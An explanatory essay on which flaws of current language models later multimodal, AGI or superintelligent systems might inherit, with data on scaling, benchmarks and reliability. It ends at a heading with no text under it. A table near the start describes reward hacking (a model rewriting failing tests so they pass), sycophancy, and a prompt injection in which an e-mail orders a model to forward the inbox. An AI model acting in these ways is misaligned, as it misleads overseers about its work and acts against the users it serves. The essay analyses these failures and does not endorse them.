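# Whether multimodal models, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence would inherit the flaws of today's language models

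## What are the flaws, and when does a new system inherit one?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text and then trained further to make it useful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The best of them reach gold-medal level in programming contests, yet they still invent facts and get questions wrong that most people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 deliberately easy prompts. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on reliability, which required them to be right every time across repeated runs and closely related versions of a question.

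Whether later systems will share such failures depends on what causes each one, and most of the suspected causes lie in how developers make language models today.

### How developers make a language model

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens (whole words, fragments of words or single characters) and gives each an ID number. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts from single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full, usually at 30,000 to 300,000 tokens. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. The splits also vary between developers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens in Claude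 and five in Gemini.

Training then runs over trillions of tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the token that came next in the text had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for *p* = 0.5 and about 4.6 for *p* = 0.01. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty. This average falls so regularly with model size and training data that researchers fit formulas to it, known as scaling laws. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a model that gives high probability to a popular falsehood gets a low penalty wherever the training text repeats it.

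Nearly all current models share one network design, the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, converts those scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Every token passes through the same number of layers, so an easy question and a hard one get the same number of computing steps per token.

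A model fresh from this training continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Post-training covers everything that comes afterwards. *What's Wrong with Large Language Models* (Dietterich, 2024) describes one common method, in which people rate the model's outputs and developers train a reward model to predict the ratings. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then adjusts the language model to increase the predicted reward while changing its probabilities as little as possible. Developers also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and train models on the outputs of other models (distillation).

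Many recent models also do test-time reasoning, in which they generate text to work through a problem before they answer. Each token they write becomes input for the next, so they can write down intermediate results, and a long calculation no longer has to fit into one pass through the layers.

### The flaws and their suspected causes

The causes in the table fall under five headings: the training objective, the architecture, the data, the reward and the input channel (the route by which text or images enter the network).

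| Flaw | What happens | Everyday example | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact | It supplies a birthday for a person whose birthday appears nowhere in its training data | Objective, data and reward: plausible text scores well, rare facts leave little trace, and graders give no credit for "I don't know" |
| Inconsistency on easy tasks | A correct answer turns wrong on a second run or after a small rewording | It sorts a guest list correctly on Monday and drops a name on Tuesday | Objective and data: performance depends on how common the task and its wording were in training |
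| Failures of computation and memory | The model loses track of a long calculation or a detail in a long document | It overlooks a condition on page 3 of a 90-page lease | Architecture: fixed work per token, and attention spread over many tokens |
| Weak perception | The model misreads what an image plainly shows | It miscounts the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them | Input channel and data: coarse encoding of images, and training dominated by text |
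| Openness to hostile input | Input designed to mislead makes the model err or act against its instructions | It summarises an e-mail, finds an order in it to forward the inbox, and obeys | Input channel: instructions and material to work on arrive in one stream of tokens |
| Sycophancy | The model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy | It praises a weak business plan because the user is proud of it | Reward: raters tend to prefer agreement |
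| Reward hacking | The model scores well on a measure without doing what its developers intended | Asked to fix a program that fails its tests, it rewrites the tests | Reward: the measure and the intention come apart |

These are suspected causes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Dietterich traced most of the problems he listed to a single cause: a language model is a statistical model of a knowledge base, but people use it as if it were the knowledge base. His example is a table of four business executives, three from California and one from Oregon. Someone asks where Karen Lynch works. She works in Rhode Island, but she is not in the table. A database would return "unknown", while a statistical model of the same table would return California with 75% probability and Oregon with 25%.

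That account fits hallucination well, but it explains little about reward hacking, where a model may have correctly identified what the developers wanted. Even hallucination seems to have more than one cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) draws together earlier theoretical work that attributes it both to the rarity of some facts and to training and testing practices that reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. A developer could fix the grading without making the rare facts any more common. So it makes more sense to follow each cause separately than to ask whether new systems will inherit "the flaws of language models" as a group.

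### Three kinds of successor

A natively multimodal model trains from the start on text together with images, sound or video, unlike a text model to which developers later add a vision component. The software typically cuts images into small patches and recordings into short slices, then feeds these to the network alongside the text tokens.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of them.

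"Natively multimodal" describes how a system is built, while "AGI" and "superintelligence" describe how capable it is and leave its construction open. The three are therefore not steps on a single scale, though people often list them that way. A small natively multimodal model can be much weaker than a large text model, and an AGI might be a transformer trained on next-token prediction or a system that doesn't use tokens. We can examine the design of a natively multimodal model to see which causes of today's flaws it keeps. For AGI and superintelligence, we can only say which causes a system would keep if engineers built it in a particular way. The ability these terms require does rule out some flaws, because a system that still failed at some cognitive task to a disabling degree would not qualify as either.

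### When a flaw counts as inherited

A successor inherits a flaw when it keeps the flaw's cause and shows the flaw as a result. For any flaw and any successor, there are three possible outcomes.

- **The flaw passes on.** The successor keeps the cause and nothing corrects it. A new model that learns from the same kind of human ratings will probably be sycophantic too.
- **The flaw vanishes.** The new design removes the cause, or something else makes up for it. Scratch paper can correct an arithmetic error even though the layers beneath it are the same.
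- **The flaw returns in another form.** The old cause is gone, but a new one produces a similar failure. A model that checks its facts on the web may stop inventing them and start repeating whatever a bad website contains.

A resemblance between two systems' flaws is not enough to meet the test, because the systems can make the same mistake for unrelated reasons. A fix for one will then do nothing for the other.

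It also needs to distinguish flaws of language models from limits that bind any learner, humans included. Nobody could infer "Rhode Island" from Dietterich's table. Not knowing is a limit, and every successor will have some gaps in its knowledge. Answering "California" as though it were established is a flaw, because the model could have abstained (declined to answer, or said that it did not know). Poor calibration, a mismatch between a system's confidence and how often it is right, is also a flaw, since a system can know little and still be well calibrated about it. Human experts are far from perfectly calibrated, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concedes, but they typically have a better sense than language models of where their competence ends.

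Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every computable model must be wrong on some questions, whatever its architecture. If so, a superintelligent computer program would also be wrong on some questions, because of this general limit rather than a flaw inherited from today's language models.

### A worked example: counting letters

For a long time, language models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is that tokens hide the letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives an ID number for each piece instead of its letters.

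Although tokens hide a word's letters, a model can still learn them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that letter counts add up across tokens, so one r in "str", none in "aw" and two in "berry" make three. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and sum them. But it has to learn these spellings because it can't read them directly, and it has to learn similar ones many times. GPT-4's vocabulary has eleven separate tokens for variants of "apple" alone.

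Models may fail because they never learn the letters or because they cannot count them. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on a related task, giving the length of a word. Without test-time reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% on words of one token to 46.2% on words of six or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, so this drop alone is weak evidence that tokenization is the cause. Random strings matched to English words in length provide better evidence. Tokenizers cut these strings into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2, which should make individual letters easier to identify. Across several character tasks, models did significantly better on the random strings in 23 comparisons and on English in 2. Another 172 comparisons showed no significant difference, so the effect looks real but inconsistent.

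Other results suggest that the problem is counting. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models how often a given letter occurs in a word. Correct answers had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average) but a clear negative correlation with the true count (−0.31), meaning the models were wrong more often when the letter occurred more often. Tokens mattered more when the models had to give a letter's position, and accuracy on that task fell as the token containing the letter grew longer. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) reports that feeding models single characters instead of word fragments did not help them. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues the opposite, that even a model that counts perfectly fails if it cannot identify the letters in its tokens.

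Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside small models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. A simple classifier could recover the right count from the early and middle layers, but components in the last layers suppressed the correct answer, and the models scored close to chance. Tokens therefore did not hide the letters well enough to explain the error, at least in those models. Letter-counting errors seem to come partly from tokens hiding the spelling and partly from poor tallying.

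Experiments that remove the first cause support this. Rabe and colleagues added spelling information to the vector of each token in a small model, and its accuracy at letter counting more than doubled, from 12.6% to 27.4%, but remained low. The model failed to spell any words backwards correctly with or without the change. In *Bolmo* (2025), Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues went further and converted a finished model from tokens to bytes, the small units in which computers store text (one per letter in plain English). Its score on a test of character skills rose from 56.9 to 78.6. They had also added training data for these skills, but the byte model still scored higher than a token model trained on the same additions. Three earlier byte models, built from scratch, scored below the original token model, so exposing the letters does not by itself teach a model to use them.

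A successor that keeps word-fragment tokens keeps the first cause, and can avoid the flaw only by correcting for it. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, every leading model still used these tokens in December 2025. Greater size can correct part of the flaw. Within one family of models, Larni and colleagues found that accuracy on word length rose from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 95.8% at 27 billion. Test-time reasoning often helps as well, since a model can spell the word out before it counts, although one model got worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning switched on (88.6% against 95.2%). A correct answer to the famous "strawberry" question is weak evidence that the flaw is gone. By November 2025 leading chatbots answered it correctly when asked directly, but Rabe and colleagues could still make them fail with misspelled or made-up words, and found signs that developers had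 trained them on the original question.

A successor that works on bytes removes the first cause and, with suitable training, may lose most of the flaw. A model that reads text from a picture may fail for a different reason. One prompt in Kelly and colleagues' exam shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, and models from several developers get it wrong. The image contains every letter, so text tokens cannot be the whole explanation. The model also has to pick out small shapes and match each to its colour. If it fails at that step, the error is visual, and a better text tokenizer would not fix it.

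## Which weaknesses have gone as models grew, and which have stayed?

Larni and colleagues found that, within one family of models, larger models were much better at giving the length of a word. Developers have relied on that pattern for years, training a larger model on more text when one fails at something. This reliably improves next-token prediction, but its effect on particular weaknesses has been far less consistent.

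### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final loss *L*, the average penalty per token:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers chose to fit the results.

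*E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. Nobody can be certain which word follows "She ordered a", so some loss remains however good the model is. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow, but slowly. With the published exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), ten times the parameters cut *A*/*N*^α to 46% of its size, and ten times the data cut *B*/*D*^β to 52%.

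Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7, the formula gives:

| Term | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| *A*/*N*^α | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| *B*/*D*^β | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| *L* | 1.94 | 1.81 |

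Training compute grows roughly with *N* times *D*, so the model in the second column takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. The part of the loss that training can reduce falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the true next token a geometric average probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%. An ideal predictor would reach about 18%.

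The constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They got *E* = 1.82 and noticeably different values for the data term. With their constants, the worked example gives 1.97 and then 1.89. Rounding caused part of the discrepancy, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the method as widely used, but newer formulas compete with it. On one set of training runs, the formula in *Skaling* (2026) roughly halved the error within the fitted range (0.41 against 0.77), though the two formulas' errors were nearly equal at the farthest extrapolation (2.32 against 2.46).

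None of these constants is a minimum rate of mistakes. *E* measures how unpredictable text is, and a system can be unsure of the next word while getting every fact right.

### What an average can hide

Suppose an obscure fact comes up once in every million tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that token, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.1. Learning the fact therefore lowers the average loss by 0.0000045, while the tenfold step in the table lowers it by more than 0.1. A model could make that step without learning this fact, or while getting worse at thousands of equally rare things, and nobody could tell from the average.

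Test scores have the same problem. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, gave 29,386 questions about images to each of 19 open models from four families. Overall accuracy mostly rose with size. They then compared every pair of models within a family on each type of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly on a type with at least 20 questions. On jigsaw puzzles, for example, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 84% and the 32-billion version 62%.

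Many of the 375 reversals may be noise. Only 133 were statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Models in the same family can also differ in training as well as size. But 13 types of question produced reversals in at least three of the four families, which is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also switched off test-time reasoning, so models that use it might recover some of the losses.

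### Benchmarks that fell quickly

Several tests that exposed a large gap between models and people have lost most of their difficulty within a year or so.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and OpenAI's own results table of September 2026 lists a score of 95.0%. Better training in how to reason, a larger reasoning budget, a bigger model or practice on similar puzzles could explain the rise. Simply adding test-time reasoning cannot, because o3 already used it.

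ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the series, released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, according to the foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's neutral harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's system, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The model was the same both times, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness, not from size or training. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is harder to attribute to particular causes, because Astra differs from the March models in many ways.

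FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology outlet QbitAI (2026). OpenAI now reports 98% for Astra. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch AI replaced the problem set in June 2026 to correct errors. The corrections cannot explain a rise of that size, but errors in the test may have caused some of the earlier failures. Here too, it is unclear how much of the rise came from model size, longer reasoning, tools or training on similar mathematics.

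Outsiders can seldom settle such questions for the leading models, because their developers don't publish the number of parameters. Research on open systems shows that growth isn't always necessary. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which smaller models beat much larger ones when researchers matched or optimised the computation spent on each answer. Targeted training may also explain why some weaknesses have gone, and Rabe and colleagues found signs of it for the "strawberry" question.

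The headline scores may overstate Astra's abilities a little. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, criticised OpenAI for revising several of Astra's figures around the launch. They said the figures changed because OpenAI had repeated the tests with slightly different prompts, software or computing budgets in search of the best result. If so, the figures show what the model can do under ideal conditions. Live Science also lists tests on which Astra did worse than its predecessor, including customer support and reasoning over long documents. On AutomationBench, which asks a system to complete business tasks across several applications, Astra scored 41.4% by OpenAI's own figure, despite a near-perfect score on a test of expert mathematics.

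### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some weaknesses have grown with size. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which bigger models did worse. The organizers received 99 entries and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private models that entrants could not tune their tasks to. Eleven entries won a third prize, but none met the criteria for a higher one, partly because the entrants had not shown that the failures would have serious consequences outside the test.

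The winning tasks are easy for people. Hired checkers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. In one task, called Memo Trap, the model must complete the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models more often chose "fonder" because they had learned the proverb better. Next-token training had rewarded them for learning it, so in this case the failure is a consequence of better prediction.

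McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for such reversals:

- The model repeats memorised text instead of following the prompt, as in Memo Trap.
- It imitates bad patterns in the training data, such as common human errors of logic.
- It carries out an easier task that resembles the real one. Asked what a beagle is *not*, it answers "dog".
- It picks up an accidental pattern in the worked examples it receives.

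These are explanations after the fact, and the contest did not test them by changing the training.

Many of the trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and nearly five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of the eleven tasks. It got worse and then better on six, and improved throughout on one. The results changed again with GPT-4, which McKenzie and colleagues could check on only some of the tasks.

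| Task | What the model must do | PaLM, as size grows | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | Conclude that John has no pet, given that any pet of his would mean a dog and he has no dog | Worse, then better | Near-perfect |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, whatever its outcome | Worse, then better | 100% |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would help to answer a question | Worse | Good |
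| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Worse | Mixed |
| Memo Trap | End a familiar saying with a different word | Worse, then slightly better | Below chance and below every GPT-3 model |

Even after the upturn, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on Modus Tollens and Memo Trap. Wei and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models are good enough to do the easier, wrong task, and that only larger ones can ignore it and do the right one. They describe this explanation as speculative and did not test it.

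Their other experiments do separate size from other remedies, because they changed the prompt but not the models. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on all four remaining tasks. When the example also spelled out its reasoning, PaLM models of every size scored close to 100% on Modus Tollens. Even the 1-billion-parameter model could do the logic with the right prompt, so its small size had not been the obstacle.

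Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some ordinary test problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 such problems from standard benchmarks, making up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. The average effect on these problems was very large, but partly because the researchers had selected problems that showed it. Asking for short answers could reverse the ranking, which again suggests that the larger models had the ability to solve these problems but were hindered by the way they answered.

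### Wrong answers where there used to be none

A model can also become less dependable while becoming more accurate. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, each with 15 wordings. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. They also sorted answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, whereas most tests count the last two together.

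Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an earlier model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. If a later model answers 60 correctly and avoids 5, it gets 35 wrong. A person who relies on the later model will see more false answers, even though its accuracy has doubled.

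The gains were also uneven. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. No LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly. The study found that simple science questions for GPT-4 were the only range of easy questions in which a user could safely stop checking the answers.

The study can only partly separate the effects of size and post-training. BLOOM and LLaMA offer nine pairs of models that differ only in post-training. In the GPT family, the four original GPT-3 models differ only in size, while the largest of them and its next three successors all have 175 billion parameters and differ in post-training. But the study gives no size for GPT-4, so its gains over GPT-3.5-turbo could come from either size or post-training. The study also counts any output that failed to address the question as "avoidant",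 including rambling from small models, so some of the avoidance that later models lost was not caution. Replacing irrelevant replies with plausible errors is still a problem, because the errors are harder to spot.

The models in that study are now old. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 systems, but they present these as anecdotes, which cannot show how common the failures were. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested sensitivity to wording by comparing ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that also covers close variants of each instruction. For instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and the much smaller Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%, so the stronger model was far more reliable on this measure, though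 not fully reliable.

The length of an answer may matter as well. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that scaling narrowed the gap in knowledge at the start of an answer by up to seven times, while the decline in quality within the answer grew by up to 39 times. This is a single-author preprint and both figures are extremes, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, a benchmark with one-word answers would measure the improvement but not the decline.

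### When longer reasoning hurts

Test-time reasoning fixed several of the contest's failures, but it can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which nine reasoning models did worse the longer they reasoned. In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have, which is always two.

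Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, and 85% to 90% with long reasoning. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, but it did poorly when the question resembled a famous paradox. It did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

The researchers varied the length in two ways. In one set-up, they told the model how much to reason. In the other, they let it answer each question five times and sorted the answers by length. A long answer in the second set-up might be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. R1 declined steeply only in that set-up, so its decline is weak evidence that longer reasoning made it worse. Claude Opus 4 declined in both, which is stronger evidence that longer reasoning hurt that model.

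The problem was also limited to certain tasks. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests, and little on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. When the models had to predict students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led some of them to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

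Later experiments have reproduced the effect on other tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same method of sorting answers by length. Without distractions, longer reasoning helped on two benchmarks and hurt on two. With misleading material in the prompt, it hurt on every benchmark and for every model tested, though here too the longer reasoning may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that is only wasteful from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one, and treats the second as a problem that shorter answers alone won't solve. Both papers came out before GPT-6 Astra, so it is an open question whether the newest systems still behave this way.

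### Forecasting from this record

Most of the trends found in the contest did not continue when Google tested a larger model, so it was wrong to call those failures permanent. It was also wrong to expect scale to fix everything, since GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than models a fraction of its size.

The cause of a failure is a better basis for forecasting whether it will last. If a model fails because it lacks a skill that would help it predict text, more parameters and data will probably help in time. If the training text favours the wrong answer, better prediction can make the failure worse, and the remedy has to be something else, such as a worked example, a chance to reason or different post-training. This approach would have correctly predicted many of the cases above, but not all. Failure on the Modus Tollens task looked like imitation of a common human error, which more training on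 human text should have strengthened, but GPT-4 solved the task almost perfectly.

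## Why do models that solve hard problems still fail easy ones?

Benchmarks such as FrontierMath mostly record whether a model can solve a problem. A company that uses a model to read invoices needs it to get every invoice right. A model can do very well on the benchmark and still get some invoices wrong, because it doesn't always give the same answer to the same question.

Part of this variation is deliberate. The software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. Developers can make it pick the most likely token every time, but some variation remains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026)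 lists this among the reasons why repeated runs differ even at fixed settings. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and everything the model writes afterwards may change.

### Right once and right every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* are right. If a model has probability *p* of answering a prompt correctly and the attempts are independent, then:

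pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

pass^k = *p*^k

With *p* = 90% and four attempts, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%. More attempts push pass@k towards 100% and pass^k towards zero.

Researchers often collect more than *k* answers and check every set of *k* among them. Suppose a model answers a prompt six times and gets five right. Every set of four answers contains a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the fifteen possible sets contain only correct answers, so pass^4 is 33%.

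Pass@k is the better guide when someone can easily recognise a right answer, as when a program checks a proof, and pass^k is better when nobody checks.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind test of easy questions, around pass^k. They started with social media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models, then added public lists of failures and elementary-level exams. From these sources they compiled a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted it into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a rule.

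They then wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five test models, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. This produced 321 candidate questions. The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, each with one of these seed questions and three variations. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only.

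The main score, family pass^4, credits a model for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on four attempts, or 16 times out of 16. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the models answered each prompt six times, without web search or code.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. The lowest family score among the top five models was 80.5%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

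The family scores are lower than the single-try scores but much higher than random errors would produce. If Astra's errors fell at random, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.978^16, or 70%, and it would fail about 41 of the 136 families. It failed the equivalent of about 10. Even at 98% on single tries, the top of the range for the leading five, random errors would give a family score of 0.98^16, or 72%. All five scored higher, so their errors must cluster on particular prompts or families.

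The top five models also scored 100% on the family version of pass@4, so they could find right answers even in the families they sometimes got wrong. An average error rate of 2% is misleading in such a case because the risk of error is close to zero on most questions and much higher on a few, and a user can't pick out those few by how easy they look.

Many of these failures involve images. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers on the exam. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for another 23%. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, which partly explains the high share of visual errors, but the figures imply that a prompt with an image caused, on average, at least about twice as many errors as a text-only prompt.

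Kelly and colleagues also found that extra test-time reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A plausible explanation is that reasoning works on what the network has already extracted from the image. If the network has merged two mugs into one, more reasoning may not separate them.

### What the exam can't measure

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail easy questions in general. Five models answered each question four times, and one wrong answer among those 20 was enough for the question to qualify. Even if every model had a 99% chance of answering correctly each time, there would be an 18% chance of at least one wrong answer. Some questions may therefore be in the exam because of a chance error, while others expose a lasting weakness.

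Google is also running a public competition, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and the winning entries may shape later versions of the exam. If the exam keeps adding questions that models fail, leading models could keep missing some of them even as such failures become rarer in ordinary use.

The exam also comes from Google DeepMind, which develops some of the models being tested. The company keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private, which makes it harder to train models on the answers but prevents outsiders from checking most of the questions. The exam does not obviously favour Google, since OpenAI's models took the top two places on single tries.

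People don't get every easy question right either. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, well below Astra's score, even though the researchers had kept only seed questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly. If their errors were independent, the raters would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time, although their errors probably cluster too.

Language models are therefore not alone in slipping on easy questions, but they slip on different ones than people do. A person who can prove a theorem can usually also see which mugs are steaming, so we expect someone who can do the harder task to manage the easier one. The exam shows that this expectation is unreliable for models.

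### Errors in long tasks

An error rate that does little harm on single questions can ruin a task with many steps. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that one error spoils the result. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^n. The chance of success falls to one half at

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
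|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a chart of single-question scores, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. The same arithmetic can therefore support optimism about better models or pessimism about current ones.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used compounding errors to argue against next-token models in talks from 2023. He assumed that every token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. If *e* were one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in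 22,000 attempts.

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and still reach the right answer, so either errors are very rare or many of them don't ruin the answer. The usual reply to LeCun is that a model can notice a mistake and correct it later in the text. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten. Uncorrected errors then affect only 0.1% of steps, and the chance of having none falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69.

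Even if we accept this reply, uncaught errors still compound. But that is true of any system that works in steps, including a person, so the argument isn't specific to next-token prediction. How much errors compound in a later system will depend on how many of them it can catch.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on long tasks that required no planning or outside knowledge. The models received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, they had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when smaller models made no errors when tested on just one turn.

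Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, partly because the models were more likely to make mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but test-time reasoning did. Errors made without reasoning were therefore not independent, so LeCun's formula was too optimistic in that respect, but the results with reasoning support the reply to him.

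METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was about an hour, but its 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes. Newer models have far longer horizons, but the gap still shows how much shorter tasks had to be for that model to complete them more reliably.

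If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80% horizon would have been about 19 minutes. The actual horizon was shorter, as we would expect if tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. But the difference is small, and both horizons come from a curve fitted to the results, so this is only weak evidence that they do.

### Have newer agents become more reliable?

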